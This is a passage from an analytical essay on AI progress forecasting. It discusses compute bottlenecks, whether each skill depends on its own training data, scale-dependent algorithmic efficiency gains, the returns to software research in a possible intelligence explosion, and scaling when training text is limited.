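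- A frontier-sized experiment costs 10 times as much as before, and the lab runs the same number. It seems unable to do without experiments even when they become expensive, which implies a σ of 0.

Whitfill and Wu can't tell from their data which version is right, partly because they had no figures for each lab's research compute. They assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so the second estimate "could be badly wrong". The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments implies that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two figures may define research differently. An error in the assumed ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over time.

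The first estimate isn't stable either. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices another way. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold that matters in their model. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

Work from 2026 hasn't settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute could limit progress but leaves it out of its model.

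### Davidson's reply on compute bottlenecks

Davidson addressed this problem a few months before Whitfill and Wu, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was responding to an argument from Epoch AI based on American manufacturing, where one study found a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital, equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar and a were 0.5, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold without more compute. Davidson was told that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the maximum speedup between about 2-fold and 100-fold.

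He doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate them from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster.

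Davidson also argues that substitution gets easier with time. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce may have too few machines, but over the years it can reorganise to use the extra people. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues that experiments are the scarce input, and that better algorithms allow more of them on the same chips. Critics could answer that only near-frontier experiments count. Davidson replies that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If near-frontier experiments were essential, he argues, progress in algorithms should have slowed.

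This is a good argument against strictly fixed proportions. It is weaker against a σ of, say, 0.5, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have made up for some of the lost experiments. Estimates of past software progress are also too uncertain to rule out a modest slowdown.

Davidson's most general objection is that a CES function with σ below 1 makes output depend on the scarcest input, whereas a lab may have several routes to better AI and need only one of them to work. It might extrapolate from small experiments, for example, or build better software around existing models. A similar argument applies to training, where a developer that runs short of text may be able to use RL instead. RL would then have to produce the same abilities that more text would have.

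Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. At ρ = −0.2, the maximum speedup is about 32-fold. His range comes largely from his view that a maximum below 10-fold is implausible and one below 30-fold is somewhat implausible. He discussed this view with AI researchers, but it is a judgement, not a measurement, and he notes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum. He expects compute to make little difference early in a software intelligence explosion, but possibly a lot once research labour has grown 100,000-fold. He tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute grows 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

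### Experiments that could measure substitution

Labs could learn more by changing one input at a time. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents in place of some of the human labour, or simply asking research managers how much more progress they would make with:

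- twice the researchers and the same compute
- twice the compute and the same researchers
- twice as much of both

The answers would give a rough idea of σ. If σ is 1, multiplying the first two answers gives the third. Suppose a manager expects 1.3 times the progress from either change alone and 2 times the progress from both together. Because 2 is more than 1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69, the manager believes that researchers and compute are complements.

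Managers could be wrong, and even a perfect trial lasting a few months would miss the slower reorganisation that Davidson describes. The effect of doubling a team's resources is also weak evidence of what a thousandfold increase would do.

Comparable experiments on training would be simpler in one respect, because they wouldn't require reorganising teams of people. A developer could train many models, varying compute, text and RL environments independently, then test each on many kinds of task. Li and colleagues ran a small version of this for image recognition, with 80 settings. It would be much more expensive for large language models, because the runs would have to be big enough for the results to apply to the models developers sell.

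## The case that each skill depends on its own training data

A production function with a single term for data treats court filings, computer code and videos of people folding laundry as amounts of the same input. But a million more lines of code may not help a robot learn to fold a shirt. If data for one skill does little for others, capability follows many curves rather than one, each driven by the data for one kind of task.

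We can write this by giving each skill i its own effective stock of data:

D*ᵢ = Dᵢ + Σ tᵢⱼDⱼ

Dᵢ is the data for skill i. The sum covers every other skill j, and tᵢⱼ is how much a unit of data for skill j is worth when learning skill i. If every t is 1, all data is interchangeable and a forecaster needs to know only the total amount. If every t is 0, a model learns each skill separately. People who hold this view think most values of t are close to 0 for today's models.

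### Records of work and writing about work

Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, starts from how uneven AI models' abilities are. Models could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while still far from able to practise law, and they kept losing at noughts and crosses. Reed concludes that models become good at the tasks they are trained on, rather than accumulating a general intelligence that applies to everything.

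He argues that for most work, developers have nothing for a model to practise on. Programming is the main exception, because code is the work itself and the internet holds an enormous amount of it, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to program. For most jobs, the internet offers descriptions, commentary and advice but no record of the steps someone took to do the work. A model trained to predict management books, for example, learns how people write about management.

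Reed gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which writes compellingly about strategy in the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. He compares this to training AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary instead.

Reed also asks how well AI would program today if the internet had never existed but AI developers had the same talent and computing power. He guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Even 10 billion hours is about five million people working full-time for a year. He thinks most occupations are now in the position programming would be in without the internet.

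So he doubts that greater sample efficiency would solve the problem. A learner that needs a thousandth of the data can learn from 1,000 examples what used to take a million, but it still can't learn a skill for which it has no examples.

The contrast between code and other work isn't as sharp as Reed suggests. Most public code is also a finished product that leaves out many of the programmer's false starts and repairs. Models learned to program anyway, partly because a computer can run their code and check whether it works, which makes RL easy to apply. Programming may therefore be ahead both because code is easy to score and because it is easy to find online. Reed does say that the record of programming is imperfect, and he thinks this is why even superb coding agents can't yet fully replace software engineers.

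### What developers choose to teach

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, similarly writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that researchers solve domains "when we focus on them, not really by accident". Labs treat popular benchmarks as training goals. They don't train on the test questions, but they pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that looks practically identical to them. A score that rises sharply within 18 months of a benchmark's release is therefore good evidence that labs worked on that benchmark, but much weaker evidence that models improved at anything else.

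In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel says that each skill needs at least hundreds of human experts to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. Data companies advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings.

RL doesn't remove the need for these experts, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, a thousand attempts have only about a 0.1% chance of producing anything to reward. Expert demonstrations can raise the success rate enough for RL to start working.

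Patel also thinks labs' spending reveals what they expect. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he points out that a lab doesn't need to teach a model to make consultants' PowerPoint slides in order to automate AI research. He argues that labs wouldn't pay to build in such skills if they expected models to learn them on the job soon. This is weak evidence, because a lab that expects to have models that learn much better in three years can still make money by selling one that makes good slides today.

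Patel's example of a biologist is more persuasive. Part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel agrees, but says that another laboratory may prepare its slides differently, and that every job contains many small tasks like this one. Employers value human workers because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each of those tasks.

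If Patel is right, the number of separate curves could be very large. He accepts that labs can train models on tasks many workers share, and that the cost is worth paying because a developer can spread it over billions of uses. He has doubts about work that differs between workplaces or from one day to the next.

Patel thinks the problem is mainly that current models learn inefficiently. A person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, so he thinks a model that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. Reed thinks even an excellent learner would lack the necessary experience. Forethought agrees with Patel on this point and is more optimistic about a solution. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games, so a better algorithm developed on programming tasks might learn law or accounting from a few examples.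 Somebody would still have to supply those examples, and there is disagreement about how quickly automated researchers could obtain or simulate them.

### Shortages of quantity, quality and coverage

Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher whom both Reed and Davidson credit, warns against modelling labs as "a black box separate from the world". He also points out that the tasks people need done may change as companies adopt AI, so a lab can't collect all the data in advance. Forethought uses his division of data shortages into three kinds:

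- **Quantity:** the developer needs more of what it already has, such as more articles like those on Wikipedia or more coding environments of the same difficulty.
- **Quality:** the data teaches the right skill but at too low a level. A developer might have plenty of ordinary maths solutions and need experts' step-by-step answers to hard problems.
- **Coverage:** the data doesn't show the skill at all. A developer might have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

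A single capability curve can still hold when all text is scarce or badly written, because every skill may suffer to a similar degree. Developers can also make up for some of the shortage with compute, and forecasters could account for this when they calculate effective compute, even if it takes a lot of compute to replace a little data.

A gap in coverage affects particular skills by definition. Suppose two developers use the same methods and compute, but only one has recordings of accountants at work. Their models should be about equally good at everything except accounting. If nothing else in the training data teaches accounting, no amount of extra compute will let the model trained without the recordings catch up. Any value of E that describes the gap in accounting will be wrong for everything else.

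In practice these shortages overlap. If a developer has excellent data for maths and poor data for law, the difference in quality will also make its model uneven. But a model can usually learn something from poor data, so more compute can still improve its skill at law.

This matters for forecasts because the multiplier A includes better data, and Reed and Forethought both suspect that better data accounts for much of the measured progress in algorithms. Cleaner web text might raise A for every skill, whereas recordings of accountants would raise it mainly for accounting.

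### Removing the data for one subject

If each skill depends on its own training data, leaving out that data should create a gap in the skill that remains as compute grows. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* while looking for ways to keep dangerous knowledge out of models, using medicine as a harmless substitute. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and compared ordinary training with training that left out the medical tokens.

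The largest filtered model predicted medical articles only as well as an ordinary model would have with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. The gap grew with scale. After further training to answer multiple-choice questions, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse than the ordinary model on biology, other sciences or non-science subjects.

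This is direct evidence against the claim that capability depends only on effective training compute. A forecaster who estimated one of these models' effective compute from its biology results would get a figure thousands of times higher than one who used its medicine results.

The factor of 7,000 is probably imprecise. The models spanned about two orders of magnitude in compute, so the calculation presumably extrapolates the ordinary models' trend below the smallest of them. Medicine is also a favourable case for the view because it involves so many facts. A model can't work out the usual dose of a drug it has never read about, however capable it is in general, but general ability might help it negotiate a contract.

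Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came close to running Reed's thought experiment in *Introducing talkie*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931, and another with the same architecture and compute on modern web pages. They tested such pairs of different sizes on programming. Each model saw a few example functions in Python, a modern programming language, and had 100 attempts at each problem.

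The models trained on old text did dramatically worse than the modern ones. They solved only problems that needed a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt included a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. But their scores rose slowly and steadily with scale. In the formula, t between old books and Python seems to be small but above zero, so more compute and more old text help a little.

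The old-text model was about as good as its twin at core language and numeracy tasks. It did worse on knowledge questions, but the overall gap roughly halved when the researchers removed questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered. Scanning errors in the old text may explain some of the remaining gap. In separate experiments, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same works.

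Removing data had less effect on one commercial model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model shares its predecessor's base and differs mainly in post-training, including much more RL across hundreds of kinds of task. Practice at related work such as programming may have improved its hacking. The pretraining data probably also covered hacking, so Moonshot reduced the model's training on this skill but did not eliminate it.

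### Whether gains follow spending

The view also predicts that models will improve most in the fields where developers spend most on data. People in the industry told Epoch AI that RL environments for maths and coding came first, and that environments for office work, such as using spreadsheets and filing reports, are now growing quickly. Models also became strong at maths and coding before office work, which fits the prediction.

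However, labs began with maths and coding partly because answers there are easy to check, which would speed up progress at any level of spending. A better test would track skills for which nobody has bought data. If models improved at those as quickly as at the skills labs paid for, that would be evidence against the view that each skill depends on its own training data.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel cites an estimate that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. He thinks the gap is small because data drives progress, and rivals can use a model's public answers as training data but can't learn hidden training tricks from them. But in his earlier essay, Patel suggested that labs stay close together because of staff poaching, rumours or reverse engineering, any of which could also spread training tricks.

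### Broad gains from general text

The main objection is that pretraining did produce broad gains. Developers trained early language models at larger sizes on more web text, and many abilities, such as summarising, translating and answering trivia questions, improved together without separate experts to teach each one. Reed quotes the researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that scaling used to bring "bundles of capabilities" but that labs now have to work to unlock each one. Lambert describes a broad gain even in post-training, where a small set of instruction-following examples also improved a model's maths and reasoning, though he calls this a lucky find.

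Broad gains don't prove that skills transfer, though, because the web contains a little of almost everything. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from a training set of English documents, because a few quoted French phrases. In their experiment, removing whole medical documents reduced the largest model's effective compute on medicine by a factor of only about 30, compared with 7,000 for removing individual tokens. The model seems to have learned a great deal from medical passages scattered through other documents. General text may therefore improve many skills because it covers them, and this would not help with work that nobody has written down.

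A model's skills can also be uneven and still improve together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of programming data and none for contract work, and that each unit of programming data helps with contract work as much as 0.01 units of contract data. The model effectively has 1,000 units of data for programming and 10 for contracts. If the developer collects ten times as much programming data, those amounts rise to 10,000 and 100. The model is as lopsided as before, but the added programming data has improved both skills, and a forecaster could have predicted both improvements from one number.

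The developer could also have raised the contract stock from 10 to 100 by buying 90 units of contract data instead of 9,000 more units of code. Its model would then be better at contracts and no better at programming. A forecaster who had learned the relationship between the two skills from earlier models would underestimate how much contract work the new model could do.

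## Whether an algorithmic improvement is worth the same at every scale

The assumption of a constant multiplier is the easiest to test of the three claims behind a single capability curve. Researchers can train an old and a new kind of model at several sizes and check whether the new one always reduces the compute needed for the same performance by the same factor.

### Deriving the gain from two scaling laws

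A model's reducible loss is the part of its loss above the floor that no model can beat. In a typical scaling law, it falls by a fixed percentage each time training compute, C, doubles. Suppose it falls as C^−0.05 under an old method and as C^−0.06 under a new one. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these are straight lines with different slopes, so they cross at some amount of compute, C0, where the two methods have the same reducible loss.

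If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with a different amount, Cₙ:

(Cₙ/C0)^0.06 = (C/C0)^0.05

So Cₙ/C0 = (C/C0)^(5/6), and the compute-equivalent gain, C/Cₙ, is:

gain = (C/C0)^(1/6)

| Old method's compute | New method's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| C0 ÷ 1,000 | C0 ÷ 316 | 0.3 |
| C0 | C0 | 1 |
| C0 × 1,000 | C0 × 316 | 3.2 |
| C0 × 1,000,000 | C0 × 100,000 | 10 |

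In general, the exponent in the gain is 1 minus the ratio of the old slope to the new one. If the slopes are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, as a constant multiplier implies. If they differ, the improvement is scale-dependent and can even make small models worse, as in the first row.

Because the lines are not parallel, the gain also depends on which method's compute goes into the formula. Using the compute of an old-method model at a million times C0 gives a gain of 10. A new-method model at a million times C0 matches an old-method model at about 16 million times C0, which gives a gain of about 16.

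### Many small changes that add up to little

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which they put at a 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They first looked for individual improvements that might add up to it. They ran ablations on a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replacing one component at a time with an alternative and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

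The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the normalization step, which keeps values inside the network in a stable range. A better optimizer gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of encoding word order 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function 1.17-fold. Changing the schedule for lowering the learning rate made less than 5% difference.

The combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older architecture that Gundlach and colleagues used as their baseline, while the product of the separately measured gains was 21.7. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the combined gain was 1.33 times and the product was 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so removing one does more damage than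 its original contribution would imply. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

This is a problem for anyone who calculates A by multiplying the gains from a list of improvements, even if each improvement gives the same gain at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues then included rough figures from other papers for changes they hadn't tested: a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, about 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the combined factor to about 76, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

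### Training LSTMs and transformers at several sizes

Gundlach and colleagues examined whether scale could account for the missing factor. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage at once. The researchers trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, tuning the learning rate for each architecture. They then fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

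The transformer's reducible loss fell as C^−0.093 and the LSTM's as C^−0.067. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, the formula above gives a gain that grows about 7-fold for each thousandfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

A transformer without the post-2017 changes had a scaling exponent of 0.089, close to that of the modern transformer. Those small changes therefore improved efficiency by roughly the same factor at every scale, while the gain from the change of architecture varied with scale.

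Gundlach and colleagues identify one other scale-dependent improvement, a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published an influential scaling law and advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, developers should increase model size and text in equal proportion. For large runs, the two recommendations diverge as compute grows, so following the older one wastes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas, assuming that developers followed the older advice.

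To reconstruct the history, they extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for the training budget of a notable model in 2023:

- The move from LSTMs to transformers sized by the older advice gives a gain of 352.
- Rebalancing model size and text gives 3.7.
- Everything else gives 2.6.

Together these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale. This total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and Gundlach and colleagues think the rest could come from data, tokenisation, many small innovations or errors in their exponents. They estimate that the same years of progress gave about a 20-fold gain to someone training with only 1e16 FLOP.

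The total of 3,360 is very imprecise. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction could put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held in place at 1e16 FLOP. Epoch AI reviewed an earlier version of the study and pointed out that the training runs reached only about 1e18 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings for large LSTMs could narrow the gap.

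The increase from 7.9 to 29 is stronger evidence because it comes from the range where Gundlach and colleagues trained models. It is enough to show that one of the field's most important improvements was not a constant multiplier.

The 88% share could also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies, one that puts this gain at 7-fold at 1e22 FLOP and another that puts it at 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but it grows with compute in both.

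Some gains shrink instead. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped small runs and became counterproductive with enough compute.

### Why the rate of progress depends on the reference method

Suppose a developer already uses the new method from the example at the start of this section, and increases its compute tenfold every year without discovering any further improvements. Its algorithms become 58% more efficient each year if measured against the old method, because the new method's advantage grows with compute, but don't improve if measured against the new one.

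Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic version, using a series of mixture-of-experts transformers whose compute grows at the historical rate. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. Both measurements are correct, so a claim that algorithms improve threefold a year is incomplete without the reference method and the amount of compute.

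*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reported an earlier sign of this in image recognition. The compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed to reach 88% halved every 0.67 months. Older methods may have been close to their limits at 88%, in which case even small improvements would look very large when measured by the compute older methods would need to match them.

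Progress at fixed compute is the relevant figure for a forecast in which the number of chips stops growing. Forethought calculated this from the earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study, which extended to 2025. With training compute growing as it actually did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 1e18 FLOP, it rose 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers, so the fixed-compute rate would be far lower without that switch.

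Progress might not have been this slow if compute had really stayed fixed, because researchers would have had more reason to look for improvements that help at the scale they had.

### A comparison of two model sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion to Gundlach and colleagues by a different route. They reviewed well-known improvements and classified each as compute-dependent or compute-independent. They put the transformer's gain at 20-fold to 50-fold by comparing the original 2017 models with rivals that translated about equally well. They then trained small language models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each:

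| Change | Classification | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The two above plus FlashAttention | independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query and sparse attention simplify how a transformer relates each token to the others. FlashAttention speeds up the same calculation on a chip without changing its result.

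These experiments hardly test scale dependence. One model is only about twice the size of the other, while the claim concerns many orders of magnitude of compute. Neither of the compute-dependent changes beat the baseline at either size. Multi-query attention mainly makes the finished model run faster, which a comparison of training losses can't detect. Sanderson and colleagues also left out mixture-of-experts models and the switch from LSTMs to transformers, the most likely sources of large gains.

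The bottom row doesn't fit the paper's classification well, because the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model got bigger. Taken literally, this would make those changes scale-dependent too, in the opposite direction. The drop may just reflect short training, since a full run of the standard model takes about 600,000 steps.

The first version of the study had even less evidence behind it. Josephson (2025), one of the study's authors, acknowledges in the summary *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the team had used a single small model and based its classification partly on earlier papers. Josephson also writes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, but Sanderson and colleagues' own figures for the transformer suggest otherwise. The smaller of the original transformer models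 took 3.3e18 FLOP to train, a tiny amount by today's standards, and matched or beat a rival model that had used 7.7e19 FLOP.

The benefit of an algorithmic improvement can grow with scale and still be easy to notice in a small experiment. Even if a method does worse at first, researchers may spot its promise by training it at three or four sizes and seeing it catch up. Gundlach and colleagues worry about methods that do so poorly at small scale that nobody trains them at several sizes. Researchers don't know how many such methods exist, but the number matters a great deal to a lab that can't get more chips.

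### Estimates from past models

The 22,000-fold figure comes from data on past models rather than experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from the Chinchilla formula, multiplies model size and the amount of training text by efficiency factors that grow at constant yearly rates, and finds the rates that best fit the published models. This method assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale, so it can't test that assumption. Because later models were usually larger, it may also attribute gains from scale to the passage of time.

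Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identifies another problem. The method treats all labs in a given year as having equally good algorithms. In reality their algorithms differ, and a lab may decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. This can bias the estimate in either direction:

- If labs with better algorithms also use more data, the regression credits the data with some of what the algorithms achieved. Measured algorithmic progress is then too slow.
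- If labs with better algorithms can lead the market with less data, the regression undervalues data and algorithmic progress looks too fast.

In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second. He warns against taking the exact figures seriously.

Some evidence suggests that the error makes progress look too fast. Controlled experiments give an exponent on data of about 0.37, while the 2024 study's regression gives about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce the whole 22,000-fold gain to about threefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, since the exponents could differ for many other reasons. The 2024 study attributes the difference to the scale of the models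 in its dataset.

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, calls this criticism potentially devastating in Epoch AI's 2026 review. His best guess is still tenfold progress a year, give or take a factor of five. One reason is that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 from 2020 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

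Ho finds his own estimate of tenfold yearly progress hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, although the two architectures are quite similar. He thinks that better training data and scale-dependent improvements both contributed. Scale dependence can't be the whole explanation, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. More data on past models won't easily separate the two effects. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that its dataset has too few comparable models, over too narrow a range of compute, to study scale dependence.

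### The returns to software research

Scale dependence matters most for a software intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips would stay roughly fixed. Many models of such an explosion depend on a parameter called r, the returns to software research:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is 2, doubling the total research effort so far makes algorithms four times as efficient. In the standard model, once AI can do the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Existing estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

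Ho sees two errors in these estimates of r, with opposite effects. The estimates assume that efficiency grows threefold a year. Replacing this with tenfold would roughly double r, because the logarithm of ten is about twice that of three. But the estimates also attribute to researchers gains that came from larger training runs, which makes r too high. After weighing both errors, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before his review.

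Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that scale dependence lowers r, but thinks the effect is small given how labs probably measure progress. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a lab trains its best model of 2025 with 1e25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3e25. The lab calculates from the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms that they would have needed 1e26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so it reports a gain of 1e26 ÷ 3e25, or about 3.3.

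That figure is too high if the number of chips is fixed, because the new algorithms were used with three times as much compute. Davidson corrects for this by testing the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 1e25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5e25 FLOP to match the resulting model, the gain at fixed compute is a factor of 2.5.

The correction is small because the lab compares each year's algorithms with the previous year's, so only one year's growth in compute can inflate the result. By 2025 the reference method is already a transformer, and the lab no longer counts the growing advantage over LSTMs as new progress. Even if the 2026 algorithms improved on the slope of the 2025 ones by as much as transformers improved on LSTMs, which would be extraordinary for a single year, tripling the compute would inflate the gain by a factor of about 1.5. If the lab waited until compute had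 grown a thousandfold before comparing algorithms, the factor would be about 15.

Even a small correction can matter when r is close to 1. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is about three-quarters of a gain of 3.3, so r falls by about a quarter. If research inputs tripled every year, r would drop from 1.10 to 0.83 and the predicted explosion would fizzle out. These numbers are only illustrative and don't establish the true value of r, but they show that a drag he describes as probably insignificant could determine whether the explosion happens.

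His argument also depends on a guess that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from labs doing calculations like the one in his example. He asks AI companies to publish the data needed for the corrected calculation. Estimates that compare models over many years with one fixed reference method would need a much larger correction.

Forethought also describes a picture in which each increase in compute makes a new pool of improvements worth finding. Davidson's correction adjusts the size of the improvements a lab found this year, but the lab may have found some of them only because it had recently moved to larger runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would gradually use up the pool they had. Forethought points out that this dependence on scale could make an explosion less likely, but could also make it more likely, since the pool available at some future scale might be much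 richer than any so far.

Recent experience doesn't settle the matter. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) discusses METR's finding that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed even though the company's training compute did not grow any faster. That is evidence against the most extreme compute bottlenecks. But training compute was still growing, so new improvements that depend on scale could have kept becoming available.

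### An index without a constant multiplier

The claim that fails is the constant multiplier. E = A × C, with A the same for every value of C, is wrong for the switch to transformers and probably for other large improvements. A forecaster can replace it with:

E = A(C) × C

In the example at the start of this section, a model that uses the new method has an effective compute, in units of the old method's compute, of:

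E = C0 × (C/C0)^1.2

E is still a single number, and any two models with the same E have the same loss. On a logarithmic scale, the new method makes E grow 1.2 times as fast as compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses the same reasoning to justify modelling progress as a constant multiplier. In its framework, a change in the exponent is equivalent to multiplying one of the growth rates by some factor.

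Forecasters can no longer predict A and C separately and multiply the results. In the example, if the developer's compute stops growing, A also stops growing unless someone finds another improvement. Forecasters also can't assign one value of A to everyone who uses a method, because a university and a large company could adopt the same architecture in the same year and gain very different amounts from it.

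These results do not test the one-input claim, because Gundlach and colleagues measured only the loss on a single collection of web text. An LSTM and a transformer with the same average loss might still differ in how well they recall a name from much earlier in a document.

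## How far extra compute can replace new training text

The relationship between compute and loss also depends on developers finding enough new text to train on. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. A developer that runs short of text can use its spare compute to train a larger model, repeat the same text, train on text it used to discard, or generate more text with existing models.

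### The loss that no model size removes

The Chinchilla scaling law treats model size and text as separate inputs:

loss = floor + p/N^α + q/D^β

With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A developer with plenty of text can spend extra compute on both more parameters and more tokens, at about 20 tokens per parameter under the Chinchilla advice. If D is fixed, a larger model reduces only the loss term that depends on N, so the loss cannot fall below floor + q/D^β.

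Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted the formula to 60 models that each saw their web text once. Their constants give these losses:

| Parameters | Loss with 1 billion tokens | Loss with 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.41 | 2.97 |
| 1 billion | 2.98 | 2.54 |
| 10 billion | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| No limit | 2.55 | 2.10 |

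A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 10 billion tokens narrowly beats a model of any size trained for one pass over 1 billion tokens, so no amount of compute used to enlarge the model could make up for the missing text. The table extrapolates somewhat beyond the runs used for the fit, which had at most about 1 billion parameters and 6 billion tokens.

### Training on the same text again

Until 2023, developers trained most large language models on each piece of text only once, and some researchers advised against repeating any. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested that advice in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they varied the number of unique tokens while keeping the model size and total number of tokens the same. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four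 passes over 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion unique tokens.

They summarised their results by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens, D′:

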